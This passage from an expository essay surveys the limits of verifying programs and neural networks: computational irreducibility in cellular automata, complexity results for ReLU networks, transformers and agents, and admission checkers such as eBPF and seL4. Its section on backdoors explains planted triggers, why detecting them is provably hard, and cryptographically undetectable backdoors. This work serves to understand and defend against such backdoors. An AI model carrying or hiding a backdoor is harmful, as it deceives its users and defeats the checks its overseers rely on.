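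Short tests can therefore work very well on programs that nobody designed to defeat them, but Pérez-Acle's figures don't show that they work on trained networks. He warns that a different distribution of programs would give different rates, and that his simulations do not estimate how deployed agents behave. He also judged each program's safety on a single input, so the only uncertainty was how long a violation would take to appear. A network produces its output after a fixed amount of computation, and the uncertainty is about which input will produce a bad output.

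Training and testing also change which systems remain. If someone kept only the random 24-instruction programs that passed the 8-step test, roughly half a percent of those kept would still be unsafe, and all of these would open the safe after step 8. Similarly, developers adjust a network until it does well on examples and release it if it passes their tests, so any remaining failures are ones the tests did not reach.

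### Processes with no known shortcut

An opponent's program defeats the checker it contains, but a different checker may judge it correctly at once. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, conjectures a much broader limit. He thinks many processes that nobody designed to be difficult are computationally irreducible, which means the only way to find out what they will do is to run them or do about as much work. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, summarize his principle as saying that simulating most non-trivial systems takes roughly as many steps as the systems take. A faster computer would finish sooner but would still have to perform about that many steps.

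Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton starts with a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and computes new rows below it one at a time. Each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbors. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

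Under Rule 90, a new cell is 1 if exactly one of the two neighbors above is 1. Under Rule 30, a new cell is 1 if either the left neighbor is 1 and the other two cells are both 0, or the left neighbor is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. The table shows both rules starting from a single 1 with 0s on either side.

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
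| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 can be computed with a shortcut that uses Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. Row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Replacing odd numbers with 1 and even numbers with 0 gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, and putting a 0 between neighboring digits gives row 4 of the automaton. A theorem by the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas makes it possible to tell whether any number in the triangle is odd without computing the rest. The number is odd exactly when its row number, written in binary, has a 1 in every place where its position in the row (counted from 0) has one. Finding a cell in row 1,000,000 therefore requires comparing only two numbers of at most 20 binary digits, whereas running the automaton that far takes about a trillion cell updates.

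Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30. Its center column looks random, and *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* reports that 500,025,038 of the first billion cells are 1. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether finding the nth cell of this column takes at least on the order of n steps. Running the automaton takes about n² cell updates, so even a modestly faster method would be new.

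The question was still open in September 2026. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives a compact way to represent parts of the pattern but no lower bound on the work needed to compute a center cell. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out one very simple kind of shortcut, a machine with fewer than 8,191 states that reads the binary digits of n one at a time, lowest first, and returns the nth center cell of Rule 30. For Rule 90, by contrast, a machine that compares binary digits one place at a time needs almost no memory.

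Rule 90 is easier because the patterns from two starting cells don't interfere, so one can work out each separately and combine them. This doesn't work for Rule 30, because if either the middle or the right cell is 1, the other has no effect. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) uses this difference to prove that no column of Rule 30 settles permanently on 0 or 1 if the starting row contains at least one 1 but only finitely many.

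Interference doesn't always prevent shortcuts, though. Under Rule 22, a new cell is 1 if exactly one of the three cells above it is 1. Patterns interfere under this rule too, but *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a method for counting the 1s in row m in about log m steps. It is unknown whether anything similar works for Rule 30.

### A formal definition

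"No shortcut" is hard to define exactly. Requiring every method to pass through exactly the same states as the process itself is too strict, because a method might compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct the last one at the end, and few people would call that a shortcut. Requiring only that no method be faster leaves out Wolfram's idea that the intermediate states can't be avoided. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, propose a definition that covers both speed and the intermediate states.

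Their definition applies to any function f that a computer can work out for every whole number n, such as "row n of Rule 30". An enumerating program for f computes f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). Let T(n) be the time the fastest enumerating program takes, ignoring constant factors. An approximate enumerating program produces data r₁, r₂ and so on in order, and a fixed second program can convert each rᵢ into f(i) in much less time than T(i)/i, the average time per value. f is computationally irreducible if *every* program that computes f is an approximate enumerating program, which means that any computation of f(n) produces something very close to all the earlier values along the way.

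Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can compute an irreducible function f faster than the fastest enumerating program, except by a constant factor. By the definition, any program M that computes f produces r₁, r₂ and so on as it runs. Pausing M at each of these to convert it into the corresponding value of f gives an enumerating program. The n conversions together take much less time than T(n), so the new program takes hardly longer than M. No enumerating program is faster than T(n), so M can't be either, except by a constant factor.

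The original definition is hard to apply to Wolfram's own examples. Row n of Rule 30 has 2n + 1 cells, and the average time per row is also proportional to n, so a conversion that takes much less time than that can't write out the row. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, allows the conversion to take up to a constant multiple of the average time, and explains that a stricter limit would be impossible to meet. He also distinguishes functions that are irreducible at every n from those that are irreducible only at infinitely many. If every second value of a function is 1, those values are easy to compute, but the function can still be irreducible at the others.

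The theorem shows what follows if a function is irreducible, but it doesn't prove that any particular function is. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30, factorials and the nth prime number as candidates and leave the proofs as an open problem. Zwirn's later paper also has only candidates. The definition applies to a single program that works for every n. For any one n, the fastest program prints the answer directly, but someone has to know the answer to write that program.

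### Predicting less than everything

Even if a process is irreducible, some of its features may be easy to predict. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld look for such features by coarse-graining cellular automata, or describing them in less detail. They divide each row into blocks of N cells and give each block a single value. They check whether a block's value N steps later depends only on the current values of that block and its two neighbors. If so, the block values form a new automaton, and running it predicts the block values of the original.

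Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The block values then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if all three cells above it are 1. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink steadily from both ends, so it is easy to predict when each will disappear. The coarse description leaves out the smaller patterns around them.

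Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. Rule 30 was one of the 16 they could not coarse-grain, and they don't know whether more computing power would have helped. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that a coarse description becomes almost certain to exist as the blocks get larger. When a coarse description passes the check, its predictions hold for every starting row and any number of steps, although Zenil and colleagues doubt this. They hold, much as an invariant does, because the check covers every possible combination of three neighboring blocks.

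Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row, so some questions about it are undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld call it irreducible for this reason, while under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition it is only a candidate for irreducibility. But five neighboring cells depend on only seven cells in the row above, so checking 128 cases proves that the pattern 01010 can never appear after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the coarse description based on this fact trivial, and it reveals almost nothing about what Rule 110 will do. Still, "never produces 01010" is a safety property, and the proof covers every starting row and every later step.

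*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only by extreme standards, such as perfect precision, every possible case or an unlimited future. Zwirn's definition, for example, ignores constant-factor speedups, so a program can be irreducible even though another program computes the same results several times faster and could be used to predict them. Scientists hold their own forecasts to less extreme standards, judging them by how accurate, confident and far-reaching they are. The paper therefore disagrees with some philosophers who have used irreducibility to explain why complex systems surprise us.

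Tabatabaei Ghomi overstates his case when he writes that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse description, since nobody had found such a description for Rule 30. His main argument is convincing for forecasts, because a weather forecast that is right 99% of the time is excellent. But a pre-deployment guarantee has to cover every case, which is one of the standards he considers too strict. For example, the claim that a coding assistant never deletes a file outside the project folder is false if it does so once.

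An experiment by Zenil and colleagues illustrates the difference. They ran almost three million small Turing machines (simple model computers) on 21 inputs each, for up to 1,000 steps per input. When a machine did not finish on an input, they used software to look for a formula in its other outputs. In their example, the software fills the gap in 3, 6, 9, 12, _, 18, 21 with 15. This forecast is reasonable, but it can be correct only if the machine eventually finishes on that input.

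In another respect, a guarantee requires less than a forecast, because it only requires knowing that the system will stay within certain limits, not what it will do. The proof about Rule 110 guarantees that one pattern will never appear, though it predicts hardly anything else. So even a proof that some system is irreducible would not settle whether a particular guarantee about it is possible.

### Running a language model in advance

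A forward pass is one run of a language model's network. The amount of computation it needs depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, and a developer can calculate it beforehand. The pass is certain to finish. It also hardly matters whether the pass is computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to its result. Irreducibility is a problem for someone who needs the result before the process produces it, but a developer can run a copy of the model months before the first user does.

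Each run covers only one input. There are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and a computer that had tried a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. If each run took a millionth of the computation, the total would still be under 10³³. A guarantee needs an argument that covers many inputs at once, like the proof that the small ReLU network fails whenever both inputs are negative. Irreducibility concerns how much computation a single run takes, so it neither rules out such an argument nor helps anyone find one.

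Longer replies take more passes, but a length limit guarantees that generation ends. Even without a limit, a model that always picks the most likely token is a finite machine if the software drops the oldest tokens once the window is full. With a window of 100,000 tokens, it has up to 10^500,000 states. It must eventually stop or repeat itself, but this may take too long for anyone to observe.

Agents can also write and run their own programs. If these programs can express any computation but have a time limit, Pérez-Acle's theorem applies to whatever checks them before they run.

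An agent's actions also depend on text from outside, such as web pages and user messages. A developer can reproduce the actions in a recorded session by replaying it with the same random choices, but does not have the text that the agent will receive in future sessions. The developer can test the agent on invented pages and simulated users, but these runs predict its behavior only for those pages and users. The agent may act differently if a real page differs by one sentence.

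## How hard it is to verify particular neural networks

How hard it is to verify a neural network depends on its architecture, the precision of its arithmetic and the length of its inputs. The limits on verifying programs in general don't determine the difficulty for one kind of network, so each kind needs its own analysis. Depending on the kind, the problem ranges from solvable in polynomial time to undecidable. Most results concern reachability, the question of whether any allowed input makes the network produce a given kind of output.

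### A network that counts true clauses

A feedforward network passes a fixed number of inputs through a fixed number of layers. For such networks with ReLUs, the reachability question is NP-complete.

Deciding whether some input to a ReLU network produces a given output is in NP because a "yes" answer has a short certificate, a list that records whether each ReLU passes its sum along or returns zero. The list fixes a linear formula for the network, so a checker can use linear programming, a fast standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to determine whether some input fits the list and produces the output. A network without ReLUs needs no list, and Bollig shows that the question then takes only polynomial time.

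To show that the question is as hard as any in NP, it is enough to turn logical formulas into networks. The standard NP-complete problem, satisfiability, starts from a formula made of clauses such as "a or not b", and asks whether the variables can be true or false in some combination that makes every clause true. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds a ReLU network whose output is the number of true clauses. His clauses have three parts each, but two variables and two short clauses are enough to see how it works:

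(a or b) and (not a or not b)

This formula is true when exactly one of the variables is true. The network's inputs are the numbers a and b, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The first layer supplies two quantities for each variable:

t(a) = 2 ReLU(a − ½) − 2 ReLU(a − 1)

f(a) = 2 ReLU(½ − a) − 2 ReLU(−a)

If a is 1, then t(a) is 1 and f(a) is 0. If a is 0, it is the other way round. The second layer adds up the parts of each clause and cuts the sum off at 1, so that a clause with two true parts still counts once:

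c₁ = ReLU(t(a) + t(b)) − ReLU(t(a) + t(b) − 1)

c₂ = ReLU(f(a) + f(b)) − ReLU(f(a) + f(b) − 1)

The output is c₁ + c₂, and the whole network has 13 ReLUs.

| a, b | t(a), f(a) | t(b), f(b) | c₁ | c₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
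| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows matter because the network accepts any real numbers, so the proof must rule out a higher count from inputs other than 0 and 1. Wurm does this by rounding each input to 0 or 1, with ½ rounding down. If a clause is false after rounding, all its parts were 0 before rounding, so it added nothing to the output. Every other clause adds at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds the count at the rounded point, and it can reach the total number of clauses exactly when some combination of true and false satisfies the formula.

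Suppose the formula also contains "a or not b" and "not a or b". Each of the four combinations now makes one clause false, so the output of the new network, which has 17 ReLUs, never exceeds 3. Checking all four proves this. But a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses has about 10³⁰ combinations, even though its network has only 1,201 ReLUs. A verifier that handled every such network quickly would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and so every problem in NP.

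NP-completeness is an older result, which Wurm credits to Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange (2021). Bollig proves it with a smaller network that needs one ReLU per clause. His network counts correctly only if every input is 0 or 1, so for each input he adds an output that is zero only when the input has one of those values. The verification question then requires these outputs to be zero.

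### Other requirements on feedforward networks

Deciding whether a network never produces a bad output is in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates (here, an input that produces a bad output). Wurm shows that checking several other requirements on ReLU networks is also co-NP-complete. One is that a credit-risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Another is that changing a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, never changes the decision.

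He gets the same result for non-interference, the requirement that the output must not depend on a secret part of the input. Pérez-Acle proved that, for arbitrary programs, no procedure can confirm every leak and none can confirm every absence of a leak. For a ReLU network, a verifier can take two copies, give them the same public inputs but different secrets, and check whether their outputs can differ. However, trained networks will usually fail this test. Wurm points out that if the secret is correlated with anything in the training data, the output will depend on it, though typically by far too little to matter.

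A more useful requirement would allow small differences. For example, it might say that for every applicant in one group, some applicant in another group gets nearly the same score. This combines "for every" with "for some", which generally makes a requirement harder to check. Complexity theorists sort such problems into the levels of the polynomial hierarchy by how often the two phrases alternate. NP and co-NP form the first level, where there is no alternation. Wurm places the problem of checking for nearly equal scores no higher than the second level, but has not proved that it is as hard as the other problems there.

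### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when an input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in the corner of a picture. Someone who supplies training data can plant one. To find out whether a network has a backdoor, a developer must determine whether *some* patch makes the network give *every* picture carrying it the attacker's chosen label. Even a suspicious patch can't be checked quickly, because confirming that it is a trigger means verifying the network on all pictures that contain it.

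Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the hierarchy if the values in the patch come from a finite list (a quantised alphabet), such as the pixel values in an image file. Certifying robustness to small changes in a given picture is on the first level.

The proof uses the clause-counting network again. In the two-variable example, let the patch be the input a, which can be 0 or 1, and let the network assign the attacker's label whenever the count is below 1.5. A trigger is then a value of a for which no value of b satisfies both clauses. The example has no trigger, because b = 0 satisfies both clauses when a is 1, and b = 1 satisfies both when a is 0. If the second clause were "a or not b" instead, a = 0 would be a trigger, because the clauses would reduce to b and "not b", which can't both be true.

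A developer therefore can't reliably find backdoors just by calling a robustness verifier a reasonable number of times. Wurm calls backdoor detection "provably harder" than robustness certification, but his proof assumes that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ, which nobody has proved. If P equals NP, they are all the same.

Many detection tools look for a trigger by adjusting the patch gradually, which treats its values as continuous. In the two-variable network, this can produce a false trigger. At a = ½, t(a) and f(a) are both zero, so the first clause depends only on t(b) and the second only on f(b). These are never both positive, and the count never exceeds 1. The value ½ therefore works as a trigger, although neither of the allowed values does. Wurm suggests this may be why such tools often report triggers that nobody planted, but he has not tested the idea on trained networks.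 It is also still open whether the continuous version of the problem is as hard as the quantised one.

An earlier paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), proves that under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can deliberately hide a backdoor so that no efficient detector finds it, because the network is computationally indistinguishable from one trained honestly. As Wurm explains, neither this theorem nor his own implies the other. His needs no cryptographic assumption, but it describes only the hardest cases, so a detector might still do well on the backdoors that people actually plant. Goldwasser and colleagues show that every efficient detector fails on one particular construction. Their result is more worrying for a developer who buys a model from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier can choose that construction.

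### Uncertain weights and smooth functions

All these results assume that the network's weights are exact, but analog chips store each weight only approximately, and radiation or an attacker can flip bits in memory. Wurm therefore considers whether any combination of weights within given tolerances and an allowed input leads to an unsafe output.

Uncertain weights move the problem to a different class, even for networks without ReLUs. With exact weights, each layer multiplies unknown values by constants, so all the equations are linear. With uncertain weights, it multiplies unknown values together. If a signal of 1 passes through a connection with weight x and then through one with weight y, it arrives as xy. Requiring the result to be 1 gives the equation xy = 1, and requiring two values to add up to a third gives x + y = z. Systems containing only these two kinds of equation are as hard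 as arbitrary systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. The class of problems that reduce to such systems is called ∃ℝ. It contains NP, and nobody knows whether it is larger.

More precise hardware doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result holds even if the tolerances shrink as the networks grow. The proof requires some weights to be shared by two connections, which is normal in image networks that apply the same weights all over a picture. It is still unknown whether the result holds when no weights are shared or when only one weight is uncertain. Existing complete verifiers treat the weights as constants in a linear problem with on-off choices. Wurm concludes that no such encoding of reasonable size can cover uncertain weights unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

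The difficulty of verification also depends on the activation function. For networks that use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, nobody knows whether verification is decidable. Bollig proves that for a set of functions including the sigmoid, the problem is equivalent to an open question of Alfred Tarski's about real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentials. Verification becomes decidable when numbers are rounded, as they are on a computer, but rounding adds a difficulty of its own. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying feedforward networks in finite-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification refers to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP.

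### Models that read text of any length

Text has no fixed length, so a model that reads it can have infinitely many inputs. The reachability question is then whether any text, however long, makes the model give a certain answer. For a spam filter, the question might be whether any message containing a known malicious link gets through.

NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are larger classes than NP. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it may be exponentially long. EXPSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in it. Theorists have proved that problems hard for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE have no polynomial-time solution, so these results, unlike those about NP, don't depend on whether P equals NP.

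A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995) that such networks can simulate any Turing machine if their arithmetic is exact. A single exact number can have any number of digits, so it can serve as unlimited memory. The reachability question is therefore undecidable for recurrent networks with exact arithmetic.

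Verification becomes decidable when a network's numbers have fixed precision. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin point out in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that a hidden state of D numbers with k bits each has at most 2^(kD) possible values, so the network is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. Even a thousand 16-bit numbers allow about 10^4,816 states.

State space models are a recent alternative to transformers that also carry a hidden state from token to token, with a simpler update. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, show that these models can check whether a text is a valid record of a two-counter machine's run, which makes the reachability question undecidable. If each number has a constant number of bits, the question is PSPACE-complete for models whose update can depend on the current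 token. A search for a bad text can then try one token after another and store only the current state, not the text so far.

A transformer keeps the whole text available. For each position, an attention layer scores the positions in the text and averages the information stored there, giving more weight to positions with higher scores. A transformer encoder reads a complete text and returns one answer, as a spam filter does. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove that no procedure can determine, for every transformer encoder, whether there is a text it accepts. This remains true even if the number of bits in each value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

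Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, since a checker can try every text up to the limit. Its complexity then depends on how the limit is written, because complexity is measured relative to the length of the problem's description. In unary, a limit of n tokens takes n marks, so a text within the limit is at most about as long as the description and can serve as a certificate. The problem is then NP-complete. In binary, a limit of a million takes only 20 digits, so a certificate may be exponentially longer than the description, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. For a model with billions of weights and room for 100,000 tokens, writing the limit in unary hardly lengthens the description, so NP-completeness is the more informative result.

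Fixed-width arithmetic also makes the problem decidable, even without a length limit. It has only finitely many values for marking positions in the text, so the marks must eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard.

Bergsträßer and colleagues get an even higher bound for a simplified transformer with unique hard attention, in which each position takes information from only the highest-scoring position. They show that a small transformer of this kind can demand an extremely long text. One of their examples accepts only texts of the following form, where each x stands for a letter:

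0000x#0001x#0010x# … #1111x#

At each # sign, the transformer finds the previous # and checks that the binary number has gone up by one. With four digits, the shortest accepted text has 16 blocks and 96 symbols. Each further digit makes the transformer slightly larger and doubles the number of blocks, so 40 digits require about a trillion blocks. By also comparing each block with the previous block that had the same number, a transformer can check a text that records the memory of a Turing machine step by step. This makes the reachability question, whether a transformer accepts any text, EXPSPACE-complete. For some transformers whose size is polynomial in n, the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Every test that anyone could run on such a transformer would end in rejection, even though it accepts some text.

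No text that long would fit in a real model's context window, so this bound doesn't apply to a guarantee that covers only texts that fit. The bound also depends on small details of the architecture. If each position can attend only to earlier ones and ties in attention score go to the leftmost position instead of the rightmost, the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether ordinary softmax transformers with fixed precision can describe such long texts as compactly.

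No procedure can determine, for every softmax transformer with enough precision, whether it accepts at least one text. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this even for transformers with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens, which can use only how often each token occurs. Such a transformer can still check whether the token counts solve a polynomial equation. For x² + y² = z², it would accept a text with three x's, four y's and five z's. Determining whether it accepts at least one text therefore means determining whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and the answer to Hilbert's tenth problem is that no procedure can do this for every polynomial equation.

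The table gives the results for each kind of model. "Growing" means the number of bits increases with the logarithm of the text's length.

| Model | Arithmetic | Input length | Reachability question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward without ReLUs | Exact | Fixed | Polynomial time | Bollig |
| Feedforward with ReLUs | Exact | Fixed | NP-complete | Wurm |
| Feedforward, uncertain weights | Exact | Fixed | ∃ℝ-complete | Wurm |
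| Recurrent | Exact | Any | Undecidable | Siegelmann and Sontag |
| Recurrent | Fixed | Any | Decidable | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| State space | Exact or growing | Any | Undecidable | Alsmann and Lange |
| State space, token-dependent update | Constant number of bits | Any | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and Lange |
| State space, token-dependent update | Exact | Limited | NP-complete (unary limit); PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME (binary limit) | Alsmann and Lange |
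| Transformer encoder | Exact or growing | Any | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer encoder | Fixed | Any | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer encoder | Exact | Limited | NP-complete (unary limit); NEXPTIME-complete (binary limit) | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unique hard attention | Exact or fixed | Any | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
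| Softmax, no word order | Exact or growing | Any | Undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |

### Random replies

Language models usually pick their tokens at random, which changes what can be guaranteed about them. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies the guarantee that a model never reveals a secret when prompts and replies have limited length. Certifying this is co-NP-complete if the model makes no random choices.

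If a model makes random choices when it replies, a developer might instead promise that for every prompt the chance of a leak is at most 1%. A single leaking reply no longer refutes the promise, because the promise limits the fraction of random choices that lead to a leak. Calculating that fraction exactly can mean counting an exponential number of cases. Feng and Stiller prove that checking the promise is then complete for a class that combines co-NP with this kind of counting. The problem is again in co-NP if the only random step is a final draw from a table of probabilities that the model has already computed, because a checker can read the chance of a leak from the table.

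They also tested every prompt in a small set on 48 pairs, each consisting of a fine-tuned model and a secret. For one pair, the verdict depended on whether the computer processed the prompts one at a time or in batches. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that floating-point results can depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. A guarantee about a real model may therefore have to specify both the weights and how the hardware and software do the arithmetic.

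### What memory adds for agents

A language model with fixed precision can't do everything a Turing machine can. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no single fixed-precision transformer can correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its intermediate steps. In a long enough text, the values that mark positions start to repeat and some attention weights round to zero.

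An agent can get around this limit by storing information outside the network. Qiao and colleagues analyze an agent design that runs in a loop, in which one transformer decides whether to continue, another works out the next step, and simple tools read and update a memory of unlimited size. They prove that for any Turing machine, some agent of this design simulates it, running one step of the machine in each round. If that machine is universal, the agent can run any program given in its input. The halting problem then applies to the agent, even though its transformers have fixed precision and produce short outputs.

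Memory makes an agent harder to verify but also more useful. Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Each model either answered in a single reply or worked as an agent that stored the expression and simplified it one operation at a time. At 30 operations, the agents were more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions, they sometimes did no better or even worse, because each step added a chance of error.

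A developer can make the question decidable again by limiting the agent's memory or the number of rounds. Suppose the agent makes no random choices, its tools run in polynomial time, and the developer limits the total length of a session. The outside text that led to a bad session is then a certificate, because a checker can use it to replay the session. If the limit is written in unary, the problem is in NP, as it is for a single model with limited input.

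### What worst-case hardness justifies

Some researchers draw broad conclusions from these theorems. In the position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues that human values don't provide a single fixed target for AI systems, that nobody can guarantee a system will meet such a target in open-ended use, and that systems that do meet it could still cause harm together. He bases the second claim partly on proofs that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers and undecidable for general programs.

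He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that worst-case theorems don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. But he considers the worst case the right standard for a general guarantee, which has to hold in rare and difficult situations as well as typical ones. He also says that even very rare failures can add up when people use a system millions of times.

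This defense confuses two kinds of worst case. A guarantee must cover the worst input that a system could receive, but the hardness theorems are about the worst network that a verifier could receive, such as one built to encode a difficult formula. The theorems rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast for all networks of a given kind (for the NP-complete problems, only if P differs from NP). Any actual tool must leave some true claims unproved, take too long on some networks or accept only certain networks. Tools with these limitations already verify many feedforward networks.

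The title's claim that alignment is not "solvable" is therefore justified if a solution means one procedure that can certify any system. Like Rice's theorem, the hardness results allow for a proof about a particular system, but they don't show that trained networks are easy to verify. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that makes it less likely that the hard networks are rare and fragile constructions. Even after small random changes to every weight, no sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. But the changes that training makes to weights are far from random, so this result doesn't settle how hard trained networks are to verify.

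The results are more directly useful to someone who can still choose the architecture. Feng and Stiller describe a type of attention model that can be certified in polynomial time. Its early layers combine information only from short stretches of neighboring tokens, then a single attention head takes a weighted average over the whole text, and the result decides between two output tokens. The model must be deterministic, and the length of the stretches may grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. Certifying a similar model with two layers that each cover the whole text is co-NP-complete. Large language models have dozens of layers with many heads each, so they are far outside the class known to be easy to certify.

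## Restricting the property, the program or the output

No checker can classify every program correctly, but a gatekeeper that decides which programs may run doesn't have to. It must refuse every unsafe program and admit the safe ones its users need. It can refuse other safe programs without much loss. Pérez-Acle bases a theorem about admission on this freedom to refuse some safe programs.

Let P be the set of safe programs, and let O be the programs in P that the gatekeeper has to admit. If A is the set it actually admits, it does its job when

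O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this condition exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, a confirmable set between O and P is enough. In both cases, a procedure for such a set can serve as the gatekeeper, and conversely, the programs that a working gatekeeper admits form such a set.

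The theorem doesn't help if O is too demanding. If O contains every safe program, A must equal P, and no procedure can confirm the safety of every program that never deletes an outside file. Making infinitely many safe programs optional may not be enough either. A gatekeeper that must admit every safe program of the form "simulate M on w, then delete an outside file" would still need to confirm that M never stops on w.

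Pérez-Acle's simplest workable case is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognize these from their text, and all of them are safe. But crude lists like this leave out many safe programs. He tested a list of small finite machines that contain no forbidden operation. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but it covered only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For keeping a secret, a list of machines that publish nothing covered 35.3% of the safe machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five.

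### Type systems and kernel extensions

Most programmers already work with a gatekeeper of this kind. A type system gives each expression in a program a type, such as number or text, and has rules for combining them. Before the program runs, the compiler looks for a rule that fits each expression, and it rejects the program if it finds none. A language with strict types would reject this line:

if 2 + 2 = 5 then "abc" + 1 else 7

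The line is harmless because the program would never reach the faulty addition. But the type checker doesn't evaluate conditions, and it couldn't in general, since the condition might be "M stops on w". Programmers tolerate these rejections because they need only one accepted program for a task, and they can usually rewrite a rejected program in a form that the checker accepts.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, applies a stricter check. It lets users load small eBPF programs that run inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake there could crash the whole machine, so a verifier examines each program before it runs. The verifier follows the program's possible paths and tracks the values each variable could have. It admits the program only if it can show that every memory access stays within bounds and that the program finishes. Pérez-Acle classifies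 the admitted programs as a decidable set that leaves out some safe programs. Developers sometimes have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it.

### What the proofs of seL4 and CompCert cover

Type checkers prove the same modest property of every program they accept. People can use a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a formal proof, to prove much more about a single program. seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that controls which programs can use the processor and memory. Its developers wrote a specification of what each kernel operation should do, and proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop.

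The proof took far more work than the code. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, reports writing 200,000 lines of proof by hand to verify 7,500 of the system's 8,700 lines of C. Roughly 20 of the project's about 25 person-years went into the proof and the tools for it. Much of the effort went into more than 150 invariants. While verifying the C code, the team found 144 defects that earlier use and testing had missed. Even a new feature that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify.

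The proof also depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel.

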